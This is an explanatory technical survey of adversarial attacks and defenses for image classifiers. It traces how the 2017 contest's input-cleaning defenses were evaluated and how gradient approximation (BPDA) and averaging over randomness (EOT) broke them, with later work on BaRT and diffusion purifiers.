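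A success rate means something different when the target is held out from the networks used to craft the attack, because it then measures how well those source networks stand in for the target. The momentum attack fooled the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 on 95.4% of images when that model was one of the source networks. When Xie and colleagues held it out, the success rate was 15.8%, at a perturbation budget near the top of the contest's range.

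The target networks' weights are fixed, so a rising success rate against them means that attacks have improved. That improvement is weak evidence that an attack would threaten a network that also withstands white-box attacks.

### Which gains survive a fair comparison

Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. For most of the untargeted attacks, they attacked a ResNet-50 for ten steps at ε = 16 and tested the resulting images on seven other undefended networks and five defenses. The averages below are calculated from their figures for each target. The scaling, translation and diversity attacks all include momentum.

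| Attack | Seven undefended networks | Five defenses |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Iterative | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| Momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Nesterov | 37.6% | 31.4% |
| Translation-invariant | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| Scale-invariant | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| Input diversity | 50.9% | 38.1% |

Momentum still outperforms the plain iterative attack. The Nesterov step adds about three points on undefended networks but doesn't help against defenses. Translation invariance helps only against defenses. Scaled copies and input diversity both bring large gains, but input diversity does slightly better and uses only one gradient per step.

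*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) tested 23 attacks against 11 defenses and found that input diversity beats all the later attacks similar to it when each uses the same number of image copies. Many of the later attacks' apparent improvements had come from computing more gradients.

Many later transformation attacks score far above input diversity in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which seems to contradict the previous point, but the benchmark fixed only the number of steps and not the number of copies. A version of input diversity that averages several resized copies reaches 76.4% on the undefended networks and 50.2% on the defenses, ahead of several newer methods. Wang and colleagues also found that some later gradient attacks did no better than older ones. One that replaces the sign of the gradient with a smoother function had a lower average than the 2017 momentum attack.

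Some newer ideas do work. One is to look for a perturbation where the loss is high throughout its neighborhood, which avoids the narrow regions where a plain iterative attack gets stuck. The best such attack averages 86.7% on the undefended networks and 60.3% on the defenses. The attack with the highest average over all the targets combines many image transformations with random perturbations, and reaches 96.5% on the undefended networks and 82.0% on the defenses. It too uses many gradients, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks need.

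### Current targets

The targets have also changed. The undefended networks that Wang and colleagues test include four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The defenses they test are an adversarially trained network, TSAIL's denoiser, randomized smoothing (which classifies noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote) and two input-cleaning defenses, one of them DiffPure. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* adds a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. It reports that DiffPure, a leading defense in white-box tests, is vulnerable to transfer attacks. It also finds that attacks with the same perturbation limit differ greatly in how visible they are.

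Success rates vary less across attacks for the adversarially trained network than for the other targets. Plain iterative examples succeed against it 39.7% of the time, momentum examples 40.6%, and neighborhood attack examples 47.6%. Against TSAIL's denoiser, the same three attacks succeed 5.9%, 17.9%, and 86.7% of the time.

The high starting point probably comes from images the adversarially trained network would have misclassified without an attack. Wang and colleagues count these as successes, whereas TSAIL and Xie and colleagues tested only on images that every network classified correctly. The untargeted attack that does worst against the denoiser fools it on only 1.4% of images but still has a 38.4% success rate against the adversarially trained network. If 38.4% is roughly that network's error rate without any attack, the neighborhood attack added only about nine points.

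Such errors do not help targeted attacks, and all but one of these attacks succeed against this network on at most 0.3% of images. The exception, which combines many transformations, succeeds on 45.2%, more than twice its targeted success rate on an undefended VGG-16. Wang and colleagues do not explain this result.

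## Defenses that clean or randomize the input, 2017–2018

Several leading entries in the 2017 contest altered each image before classifying it. An attacker fits an adversarial perturbation to one network's gradients, so the designers hoped that a modest alteration would disrupt it but leave the object recognizable. If h is the classifier and g is the alteration, the defended system outputs h(g(x)) instead of h(x) for an image x. This approach is convenient because g can be added in front of an existing network, often without retraining.

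Early evidence that adversarial perturbations are fragile was mixed. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that compression often reversed much of the damage from small FGSM perturbations but not from larger ones. Xie and colleagues, the iyswim team, expected iterative perturbations to be especially fragile because they overfit to one network's parameters. Kurakin and colleagues observed that perturbations look like fine-grained noise to a person, but blurring often reveals significant coarse components, which a smoothing filter would leave in place.

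### A denoiser trained on pixels

TSAIL, the winning team, trained a network to do the cleaning and described it in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. It is a U-net, a network whose first half shrinks the image into ever smaller feature maps and whose second half enlarges them again. An ordinary network of this shape loses fine detail in the small maps in the middle. A U-net avoids this by also passing each map from the first half directly to the layer of the same resolution in the second half. TSAIL's version outputs an estimate n of the perturbation, which the defense subtracts from the attacked image x′:

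x̂ = x′ − n(x′)

The obvious training loss for a denoiser is the pixel distance ‖x̂ − x‖₁ between the denoised image and the clean one. A denoiser trained with this loss removed most of the noise but gave almost no protection against the main attacks. At ε = 16 it cut the pixel distance by 62%, yet Inception v3 classified only 13.8% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. TSAIL's measurements suggest that the remaining noise was still large enough to cause these errors. It was about as large as an undenoised perturbation at ε = 4 (0.0164 against 0.0177 in the paper's units), and perturbations of that size reduced accuracy to 14.5%.

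The team also followed the leftover noise through the classifier. Writing fₗ(x) for the outputs of layer l, they measured the relative error

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

and averaged it over 30 images. The error was small at the pixels and grew from layer to layer. Near the output it was far above the error from Gaussian noise and close to that of an image nobody had denoised. Presumably the leftover noise still pointed in the direction the attacker had chosen.

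### Using the classifier to guide the denoiser

The remedy was to measure the error where it matters:

L = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁

The classifier's parameters stay fixed, and the gradient passes back through it to the denoiser. TSAIL tried computing the loss at the last convolutional layer (the feature loss) and at the logits (the logit loss), neither of which needs labels. A third version used the ordinary classification loss, which needs them.

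The denoiser trained with the logit loss left images farther from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images had been, so "denoiser" is a loose name for it. TSAIL plotted the predicted perturbation against the real one and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 for the pixel loss and above 1 for the logit loss. They concluded that the network removes some of the attack and also adds a perturbation that pushes the classifier back toward the right answer.

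For training they took 30,000 ImageNet images, 30 per class, and attacked each in seven ways:

- FGSM on Inception v3, on Inception-ResNet v2 and on a 50-layer ResNet v2 separately
- FGSM on all three networks together
- iterative attacks of two, four and eight steps on all three together

Each of the resulting 210,000 images had a perturbation budget drawn at random from 1 to 16. Training the denoiser took fewer than 30 passes through these images, far less training than ensemble adversarial training requires.

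### Which network the attacker differentiated

The table gives TSAIL's accuracy figures for 10,000 validation images, averaged over FGSM and a four-step iterative attack. The classifier is an ordinary Inception v3 in every row except the third.

| Defense | Clean | Attack on Inception v3, ε = 4 | Same, ε = 16 | Attack on Inception v4, ε = 4 | Same, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
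| Pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble-trained Inception v3 | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Classification loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

TSAIL called the attacks on Inception v3 white-box, but the attacker computed the gradients on the classifier without the denoiser. In a footnote, TSAIL acknowledged that other researchers would call such attacks oblivious. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so TSAIL could have tested attacks that took the gradient through both networks. The attacks also resembled the denoiser's training data, which included FGSM examples computed on the same Inception v3. For the attacks on Inception v4, the attacker had access to neither the classifier nor the denoiser. In a transfer test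 in the supplement, which used five networks together, the denoiser again beat ensemble adversarial training.

Within these limits, the denoiser generalized well to new classes and to another model. TSAIL trained a denoiser on 750 classes and tested it on the other 250, where it raised accuracy from 15.3% to 65.7% under the attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 16. A denoiser guided by Inception v3 also protected a ResNet nearly as well as one guided by the ResNet itself (71.7% compared with 72.9%).

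The contest entry trained its denoisers with the feature loss and 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16 and most of them iterative attacks on several networks. It averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser: the ensemble-trained Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, a 152-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNeXt.

### Random resizing and padding

The runner-up needed no training at all. Xie and colleagues put two random operations in front of a classifier that takes images 299 pixels on a side:

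1. Resize the image to s × s pixels, with s drawn at random from 299 to 330.
2. Place it at a random position on a 331 × 331 canvas and fill the rest with zeros.

An image of size s can start at any of 331 − s + 1 positions across and as many down. At s = 310, this gives 22 × 22 = 484 possible paddings. The 32 sizes together give 12,528 patterns, which are not equally likely. If each size has the same chance, the probability is 1 in 128 for each of the four paddings at s = 330 and about 1 in 35,000 for each of the 1,089 paddings at s = 299.

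The operations reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. They were tested on 5,000 validation images that all the tested networks had classified correctly without them. With the operations applied, Inception v3 still classified 97.3% correctly, and the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 classified 99.2% correctly. Because of this selection, these figures are higher than ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

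Xie and colleagues tested three attackers. The first did not know about the random layers. The second knew about them and attacked a single pattern, with the image at its original size in the center of the canvas. The third and strongest attacked 21 patterns at once: four sizes in five positions each, plus the image enlarged to fill the canvas. This attack took so much computation that they ran it on only 500 images. DeepFool, in the table, is an iterative attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction.

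| Network and attack | No random layers | Unaware attacker | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, FGSM at ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Inception v3, DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Inception v3, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Ensemble-trained, FGSM at ε = 10 | 90.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| Ensemble-trained, DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
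| Ensemble-trained, Carlini–Wagner | 0.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

Xie and colleagues interpreted the last column as success under a very strong attack. They argued that the strongest attack would have to defeat all 12,528 patterns, which was computationally infeasible. But the defense weakens from left to right across the table. When the Carlini–Wagner attack targeted 21 patterns, fewer than 0.2% of the total, Inception v3 lost about a third of its accuracy. When FGSM targeted the same number, the random layers no longer helped at all.

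The choice of attacks also made the defense look stronger. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that works, so the attacked image may end up barely across the boundary between two classes, where almost any change can move it back. An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this explanation. Randomly changing the brightness, which moves no pixels, raised Inception v3's accuracy under DeepFool from 0% to 79.4%, but under FGSM at ε = 10 it raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 33.2%. PGD uses the full perturbation allowed instead of stopping at the boundary, but Xie and colleagues did not include it.

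They also tested how little randomness is enough. A 330×330-pixel image has four possible positions on the 331×331 canvas. When the attacker optimized for three of them and the defense used the fourth, Inception v3 kept 97.2% accuracy under DeepFool, 70.2% under Carlini–Wagner and 38.8% under FGSM at ε = 10.

### Five image transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five ways to alter the image.

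**Cropping and rescaling.** The defense cuts 30 random 90 × 90-pixel squares from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions.

Bit-depth reduction cuts each color value from 8 bits to 3, which leaves eight levels about 36 units apart. Rounding erases most small changes, but if a value is close to a rounding threshold, a small change may move it a whole level.

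**JPEG compression.** The defense compresses the image at quality 75 out of 100 and decompresses it.

**Total variance minimization.** The defense keeps each pixel with probability one half and then looks for the simplest image z that agrees with the kept ones:

minimize ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + 0.03 · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the kept pixels and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring rows and between neighboring columns. A row of pixels that alternates between 100 and 108 has a high total variation. Replacing it with a flat row of 104 removes all of that variation and changes each pixel by 4, so the minimization favors the flat row.

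**Image quilting** rebuilds the image from 5 × 5 patches, taken from a database of a million patches of clean ImageNet photographs. For each location, it picks either the most similar patch or one of the ten most similar at random. The new image contains none of the pixels the attacker changed, but the attacker still influences which patches the defense picks.

Guo and colleagues measured each perturbation by dividing its Euclidean length by the image's, so their budgets do not convert directly to ε. Most of their comparisons use 0.06. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 130, changing each value by about 8 gives that ratio. They used four untargeted attacks: FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

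### Hidden weights and hidden transformations

Guo and colleagues' "gray-box" attacker has the classifier's parameters but does not know about the transformation. They first tested the defenses on an ordinary ResNet-50, which was 76% accurate on clean images. It classified 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly with cropping, and 30% to 40% with total variance minimization or quilting. Cropping may have done best because the network had trained on random crops.

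They then trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images. This was a transfer test, because the attacker had computed those images on the original ResNet-50. The results were much better, and quilting withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks. An Inception v4 that combined cropping, total variance minimization and quilting kept at least 70.4% accuracy under every attack, compared with 75.1% on clean images.

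Finally, they attacked the retrained networks themselves and left only the transformation hidden. For comparison they included the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting | Ensemble-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
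| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

With quilting, a retrained ResNet-50 kept 64% to 66% accuracy in the transfer test. Once the attacker had the network's weights, accuracy fell by 26 to 34 points, even though the quilting remained secret. Much of the earlier robustness therefore came from hiding the network. The comparison with ensemble training is also uneven, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because the ensemble-trained network faced a full white-box attack.

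They claimed that their best defense eliminated 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), quilting lowers accuracy on clean images, and total variance minimization slows classification because it solves an optimization problem for every image.

### Pixel deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, altered far less of the image. Their defense replaces a random pixel with another from a small square around it, and repeats this 100 times. In a 299 × 299 image, that is about one pixel in 900.

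The defense concentrates these replacements in the background, on the theory that attackers spread their changes over the whole picture while a classifier relies mainly on the object. To locate the object, it uses class activation maps, which mark the regions that count toward a given class. An attack usually changes the top class, so the map for that class may be misleading. In 38% of cases, however, the wrong class had been the network's second choice for the clean image. Prakash and colleagues therefore combined the maps of the top five classes, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The defense replaces each pixel with probability 1 − v, where v is the combined map's value at that pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

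A denoising step follows. A wavelet transform describes the image by coefficients for detail at different scales and positions, and the defense shrinks each coefficient c toward zero by a threshold T:

c → sign(c) · max(0, |c| − T)

With T = 5, coefficients of 12, −7 and 3 become 7, −2 and 0. The defense then converts the coefficients back into an image. It sets T separately for each part of the transform, according to how much the image varies there.

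Prakash and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet validation images that it classified correctly without an attack, and took a majority vote over ten random runs. The defense raised accuracy from 20.0% to 81.5% under FGSM, from 14.1% to 83.7% under the iterative attack and from 4.8% to 98.0% under Carlini–Wagner. Defended accuracy on clean images was 98.9%. Under FGSM, it fell to 70.4% when the perturbation's relative size, by their measure, increased from 0.05 to 0.12.

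A side experiment on pixel deflection is hard to reconcile with the idea that the defense removes the perturbation. Wavelet denoising alone gave 40.6% accuracy under FGSM. With only ten deflected pixels per image, about one in 9,000, accuracy was already 75.7%. Ten pixels contain very little of a perturbation that covers the whole image, so probably many of the attacked images were close to a class boundary to begin with.

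Prakash and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker has the classifier's weights. But the attacker computed every perturbation on the classifier alone, and in the comparison with rival methods they describe the attacker as unaware of the defense. They left out PGD, saying that it does not scale to large images. This is a weak reason, since the only difference between PGD and the iterative attack they used is PGD's random start.

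### A missing gradient, a random choice or an unaware attacker

| Defense | Easy to differentiate? | Random choice | What the attacker differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | Yes | None | Bare Inception v3 or Inception v4 |
| Resizing and padding | Yes, for a given pattern | Size and position | Classifier alone, or with 1 or 21 fixed patterns |
| Total variance minimization | No | Which pixels to keep | Classifier without the transformation |
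| Quilting | No | Which similar patch to use | Classifier without the transformation |
| Pixel deflection | No | Which pixels to replace, and with what | Classifier alone |

The guided denoiser has a usable gradient and no randomness, so its white-box claim depended entirely on the attacker not knowing about the defense. TSAIL had already argued that white-box attacks are unlikely against practical systems and that resistance to black-box attacks matters more. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) answered that even a black-box attacker may know that a defense exists and lack only its parameters. They reduced the accuracy of both the denoiser and pixel deflection to 0% at ε = 4.

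Guo and colleagues took the attacker's knowledge more seriously in theory. They cited Kerckhoffs' principle and dismissed median filtering, which the fourth-placed contest entry used, because an attacker can differentiate through the filter. They argued that a strong defense should be both random and impossible to differentiate. They never tested this idea against an attacker who knew the transformation, and left attacks designed for that purpose to future work.

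An attacker who can't compute the gradient can still try other methods. These transformations are designed to leave the picture looking much the same, so a crude substitute for the missing derivative may point the attack in roughly the right direction. An attacker can also estimate the gradient from the system's outputs, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) did by randomly nudging all the pixels up or down.

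Randomness creates a more genuine difficulty because the attacker needs one perturbation that works for most of the images the defense might produce. Such a perturbation is harder to find and may not exist within a small budget. The added difficulty depends on how much the classifier's response varies with the random choices. A classifier that is accurate on clean images must give nearly the same answer whichever size, position or patch the defense draws, and it may be similarly consistent on attacked images. The attacker also does not need to list all 12,528 patterns, since a new random sample at each step approximates their average.

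## How approximated gradients broke the input defenses

In early 2018, researchers defeated these defenses by approximating the missing gradients and averaging over the random choices. The transformations of Guo and colleagues and the random resizing of Xie and colleagues both appeared at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine papers from the conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on denying the attacker useful gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partially. Two months later, Athalye and Carlini also broke the guided denoiser and pixel deflection.

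The team called the effect obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from the defense's design. In single-step training, the network learns the masking instead.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

To attack a defended system h(g(x)), where g alters the image and h classifies it, the attacker has to know how the loss depends on the original pixels. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

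∇ₓJ(h(g(x)), y) = Dg(x)ᵀ · ∇_z J(h(z), y), at z = g(x)

The first factor, Dg(x), contains the derivative of every altered pixel value with respect to every original one. The second is the classifier's ordinary gradient at the altered image, which any white-box attacker can compute. A defense can make Dg(x) useless to an attacker in three ways.

Some input defenses include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding a pixel value or picking a patch from a database. Numerical errors can also make the gradient useless. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) calls the result shattered gradients.

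**Randomness.** If g makes new random choices on every run, a gradient computed for one run may be wrong for the next.

Some defenses make the computation very deep by passing the image through a network many times in a row, and the chain rule then multiplies one derivative per pass. Over a hundred passes, a gradient that shrinks by 10% each time falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% each time ends up almost 14,000 times as large.

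The four ImageNet defenses involve at most the first two problems.

### BPDA and a rounded pixel

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with missing gradients. An input-cleaning step has to leave the picture recognizable, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker therefore treats g as though it were the identity function, whose derivative is 1 for each pixel value with respect to itself and 0 otherwise. Dg(x) drops out of the chain rule:

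∇ₓJ(h(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z J(h(z), y), at z = g(x)

The attacker runs the image through the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to alter the uncleaned one.

Suppose a defense rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 20. A two-pixel image with values (104, 147) becomes (100, 140). Let the classifier's gradient be (0.03, −0.01) throughout the region, and let ε = 8 and α = 4.

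The exact derivative is useless here. Changing 104 to 105 still gives 100 after rounding, so the loss stays the same, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. BPDA uses (0.03, −0.01) instead:

1. The signs are plus and minus, so the image becomes (108, 143). It still rounds to (100, 140), and the loss has not changed.
2. The next step gives (112, 139), which rounds to (120, 140). The first value has crossed the threshold at 110, and the loss rises by 0.03 × 20 = 0.6.

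Without rounding, the same perturbation would have raised the loss by 0.03 × 8 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.32. Rounding erased the change to the second pixel and more than doubled the change to the first. Over a whole image these effects roughly cancel. If the levels are s units apart and the pixel values are spread evenly between the thresholds, a shift of ε pushes a fraction ε/s of them across a threshold, and each of those pixels moves by s. The average shift is (ε/s) · s = ε, the same as without the defense.

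The example also shows that the approximation is close in value but not in derivative. A staircase and a ramp, for instance, can have similar heights but very different slopes. BPDA gets the staircase's slope wrong at every point but follows its overall rise, which matters more to an attacker who moves several units.

If g is not close to the identity, the attacker can instead use any smooth function that approximates g. The forward pass must still use g itself, because the attacker needs the gradient at the image that the classifier will see. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the smooth function in both directions, their attack was either completely ineffective or many times weaker. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each approximate gradient is slightly off.

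### EOT and random resizing

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. Write g(x; r) for the altered image, where r stands for the random choices. The attacker cannot predict r but knows how the defense draws it, so a sensible goal is a high loss on average:

maximize over δ: E_r [ J(h(g(x + δ; r)), y) ]

The distribution of r does not depend on the image. The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients, and K random draws give an estimate of it:

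∇ₓ E_r [ J(h(g(x; r)), y) ] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓJ(h(g(x; rₖ)), y)

This method works well against random resizing and padding. For any draw, each pixel of the resized image is a weighted average of neighboring original pixels, so the attacker can pass the gradient back exactly, using the same weights. This also aligns the gradients from different draws. A dog's ear may land in different places on the canvas when the image is resized to 305 or 325 pixels wide, but both gradients map back to the same pixels of the original.

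Each of these gradients is then the sum of a component shared by all draws and one specific to its own draw. Averaging over K independent draws keeps the shared component and divides the typical size of the other by √K. Suppose that for one pixel value the shared component is 0.01 and the other is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single draw then has the correct sign 58% of the time, and an average of 100 draws has it 98% of the time. The attack also makes fresh draws at every step, so errors partly cancel over the run. Ten draws per step were enough against another defense in the study, which randomly switches off neurons.

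Xie and colleagues had averaged over 21 patterns that they fixed in advance. According to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, the resulting perturbations overfit to those patterns. An attacker can avoid this by continually drawing new ones.

### What remained of the four defenses

All four attacks below used ImageNet images, and the targeted versions aimed at randomly chosen classes. The perturbation limits are on the 0 to 255 scale, except the first, which is the perturbation's length divided by the image's length.

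| Defense | Attack method | Norm and budget | Targeted success | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | BPDA, EOT or both | Euclidean, 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | L∞, ε = 8 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Guided denoiser | Ordinary PGD | L∞, ε = 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Pixel deflection | PGD with BPDA | L∞, ε = 4 | 97% | 0% |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke cropping with EOT alone, and bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with only BPDA, using the identity as the approximation. They needed both methods to break total variance minimization and quilting. The best of these defenses had scored over 60% at the same budget, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reproduced that result on Inception v3 before breaking the defense.

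The paper gives two sizes for this perturbation. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change is 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the summary table. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 130 out of 255, a relative length of 0.01 is a change of 1.3 units, or 0.005 of the scale. The 0.05 is therefore probably a misprint, and the perturbations were tiny.

The attack on random resizing counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Xie and colleagues had reported a lowest accuracy of 32.8%, under FGSM at ε = 10, so the new attack reduced accuracy further with a smaller perturbation budget.

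Athalye and Carlini attacked the guided denoiser with an existing technique, running PGD through the denoiser and the classifier as one network. The denoiser's designers had reported about 75% accuracy at ε = 4. For pixel deflection, Athalye and Carlini used BPDA, treating the pixel replacement as the identity when computing gradients. This approximation is almost exact because the defense replaces so few pixels. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the model gave the target class nine times out of ten.

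### Did the attacker have to know about the defense?

The last two defenses had appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and their designers had claimed white-box robustness. They meant robustness against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the denoiser or the deflected pixels.

Athalye and Carlini objected that Carlini and Wagner had defined this "oblivious" attacker only to study an extremely weak opponent and to show that some defenses fail even against it. Many earlier defenses already withstood such an attacker, and any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

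This objection is hard to answer, partly because both original papers contain the reasoning behind it. Prakash and colleagues warned that attackers can easily circumvent a differentiable transformation by taking the gradient through it. They proposed pixel deflection because it is not differentiable, so they had an informed attacker in mind, but they did not test one. The denoiser paper criticized gradient-masking defenses for only making white-box examples harder to construct, but its own denoiser did not make them any harder for an attacker who included it in the attack.

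The defenders' best reply came from TSAIL, which argued that resistance to transferred examples still has practical value. Guo and colleagues likewise wrote that in most practical settings an adversary has no direct access to the model. They also told Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that their defense might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process.

The 2017 contest had shown that altering the image helped against attackers who did not know how a defense worked, and nothing in the 2018 attacks contradicts that. But this protection may fail once an attacker knows even a little about the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner think a compelling test should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model, and the contest allowed no queries. Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defenses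 that fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box ones too. Transfer attacks have also improved greatly since then, including those on the denoiser.

### Five warning signs

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that its gradients are misleading. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five results that point to misleading gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
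- An attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the budget, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

In each case, a stronger attack does no better than a weaker one, or an attack fails where it should be certain to succeed. The paper's best illustration is thermometer encoding, a defense tested on CIFAR-10 that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, much as a thermometer's column covers the marks below the temperature. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack at ε = 8 but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 30%, below what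 adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

Some of the ImageNet results looked suspicious even before anyone broke the defenses. With random resizing, Inception v3 did much worse under FGSM on the 21 patterns than under the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack. Guo and colleagues' network trained with total variance minimization did worse under FGSM than under its iterative version. Neither comparison fits the first sign perfectly, because Carlini–Wagner has no fixed budget and Guo's attacker ignored the transformation, but both were a reason to look for a better attack.

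The signs are useful for raising doubts, but their absence proves little, as the paper acknowledges.

### The barrage of random transforms

A defender might respond to EOT, which can average over one kind of random transformation, by adding many more kinds. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the barrage of random transforms (BaRT), published in 2019, as such a response. For every image, BaRT picks several transformations at random and applies them in a random order, each with random settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) counts ten groups of transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, and color changes. Choosing five of the ten in order would give 30,240 sequences, even with fixed settings.

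The textbook argues that the number of possibilities makes it very hard for an attacker to prepare, but the same argument had failed for random resizing. The large differences between BaRT's transformations may help it more. Swirling an image and removing its color probably change the classifier's gradient far more than moving the image by a few pixels, so the gradients have a smaller component in common and the attacker needs more random draws to find it.

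BaRT's designers tested an adaptive attack on ImageNet that combined EOT with BPDA, and claimed a robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) attributes much of this to BPDA, finding that its approximation worked poorly and made the defense look more robust than it was. Many of the transformations have exact derivatives, and an attack that used those derivatives was stronger.

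In 2018, BPDA exposed defenses whose designers had not tested attacks that work around a missing gradient, but here a poor approximation hid a weakness. A BPDA attack is only as good as its approximation, so a defender who reports one still has to show that the approximation works.

Some researchers did not give up on the approach. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) describes BaRT as one of the few defenses to keep some robustness against attacks tailored to it, and cites 29% accuracy under a customized white-box attack. That figure is for CIFAR-10, so it is weak evidence for or against the original claim on ImageNet.

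### Cleaning images with diffusion models

The leading input-cleaning defenses now use diffusion models, networks trained to turn noise into images gradually. A purifier such as DiffPure adds enough noise to the image to obscure the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps.

PixelDefend, one of the defenses broken in 2018, used a generative model to move each CIFAR-10 image toward a more probable one. Its designers dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used BPDA to bypass the generative model on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9% at ε = 8. They also describe reparameterization, a way to attack defenses whose deep computation makes gradients vanish. The attacker writes the image as x = u(z), where u is differentiable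 and the cleaning step g leaves its outputs unchanged. Since g(u(z)) = u(z), the attacker can search over z without differentiating through g.

Diffusion purifiers are random and very deep. According to *NADD* (2026), the cleaning can take several hundred steps, and an exact gradient has to pass back through each of them. Researchers have therefore often used approximations, such as BPDA with EOT or the surrogate process, which computes the gradient through a shorter chain with fewer and longer steps. *NADD* describes the surrogate process as the most precise of the approximations. *NADD* also criticizes an earlier purifier, GDMP, for hiding the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, which is unrealistic in a white-box test.

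Similar gaps appear in newer work. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a smoothing step to its defense. That step interrupts the gradient, so the adaptive attack differentiates only through the diffusion part. The 2018 tests were weak because they also left part of the defense out of the gradient, which is the problem BPDA was designed to address.

Computing power limits other tests. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) uses PGD with EOT and BPDA with EOT on 512 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The attacks run for 100 or 200 iterations on the smaller datasets but only 20 on ImageNet. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had run each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations. Noisy gradients usually require more steps.

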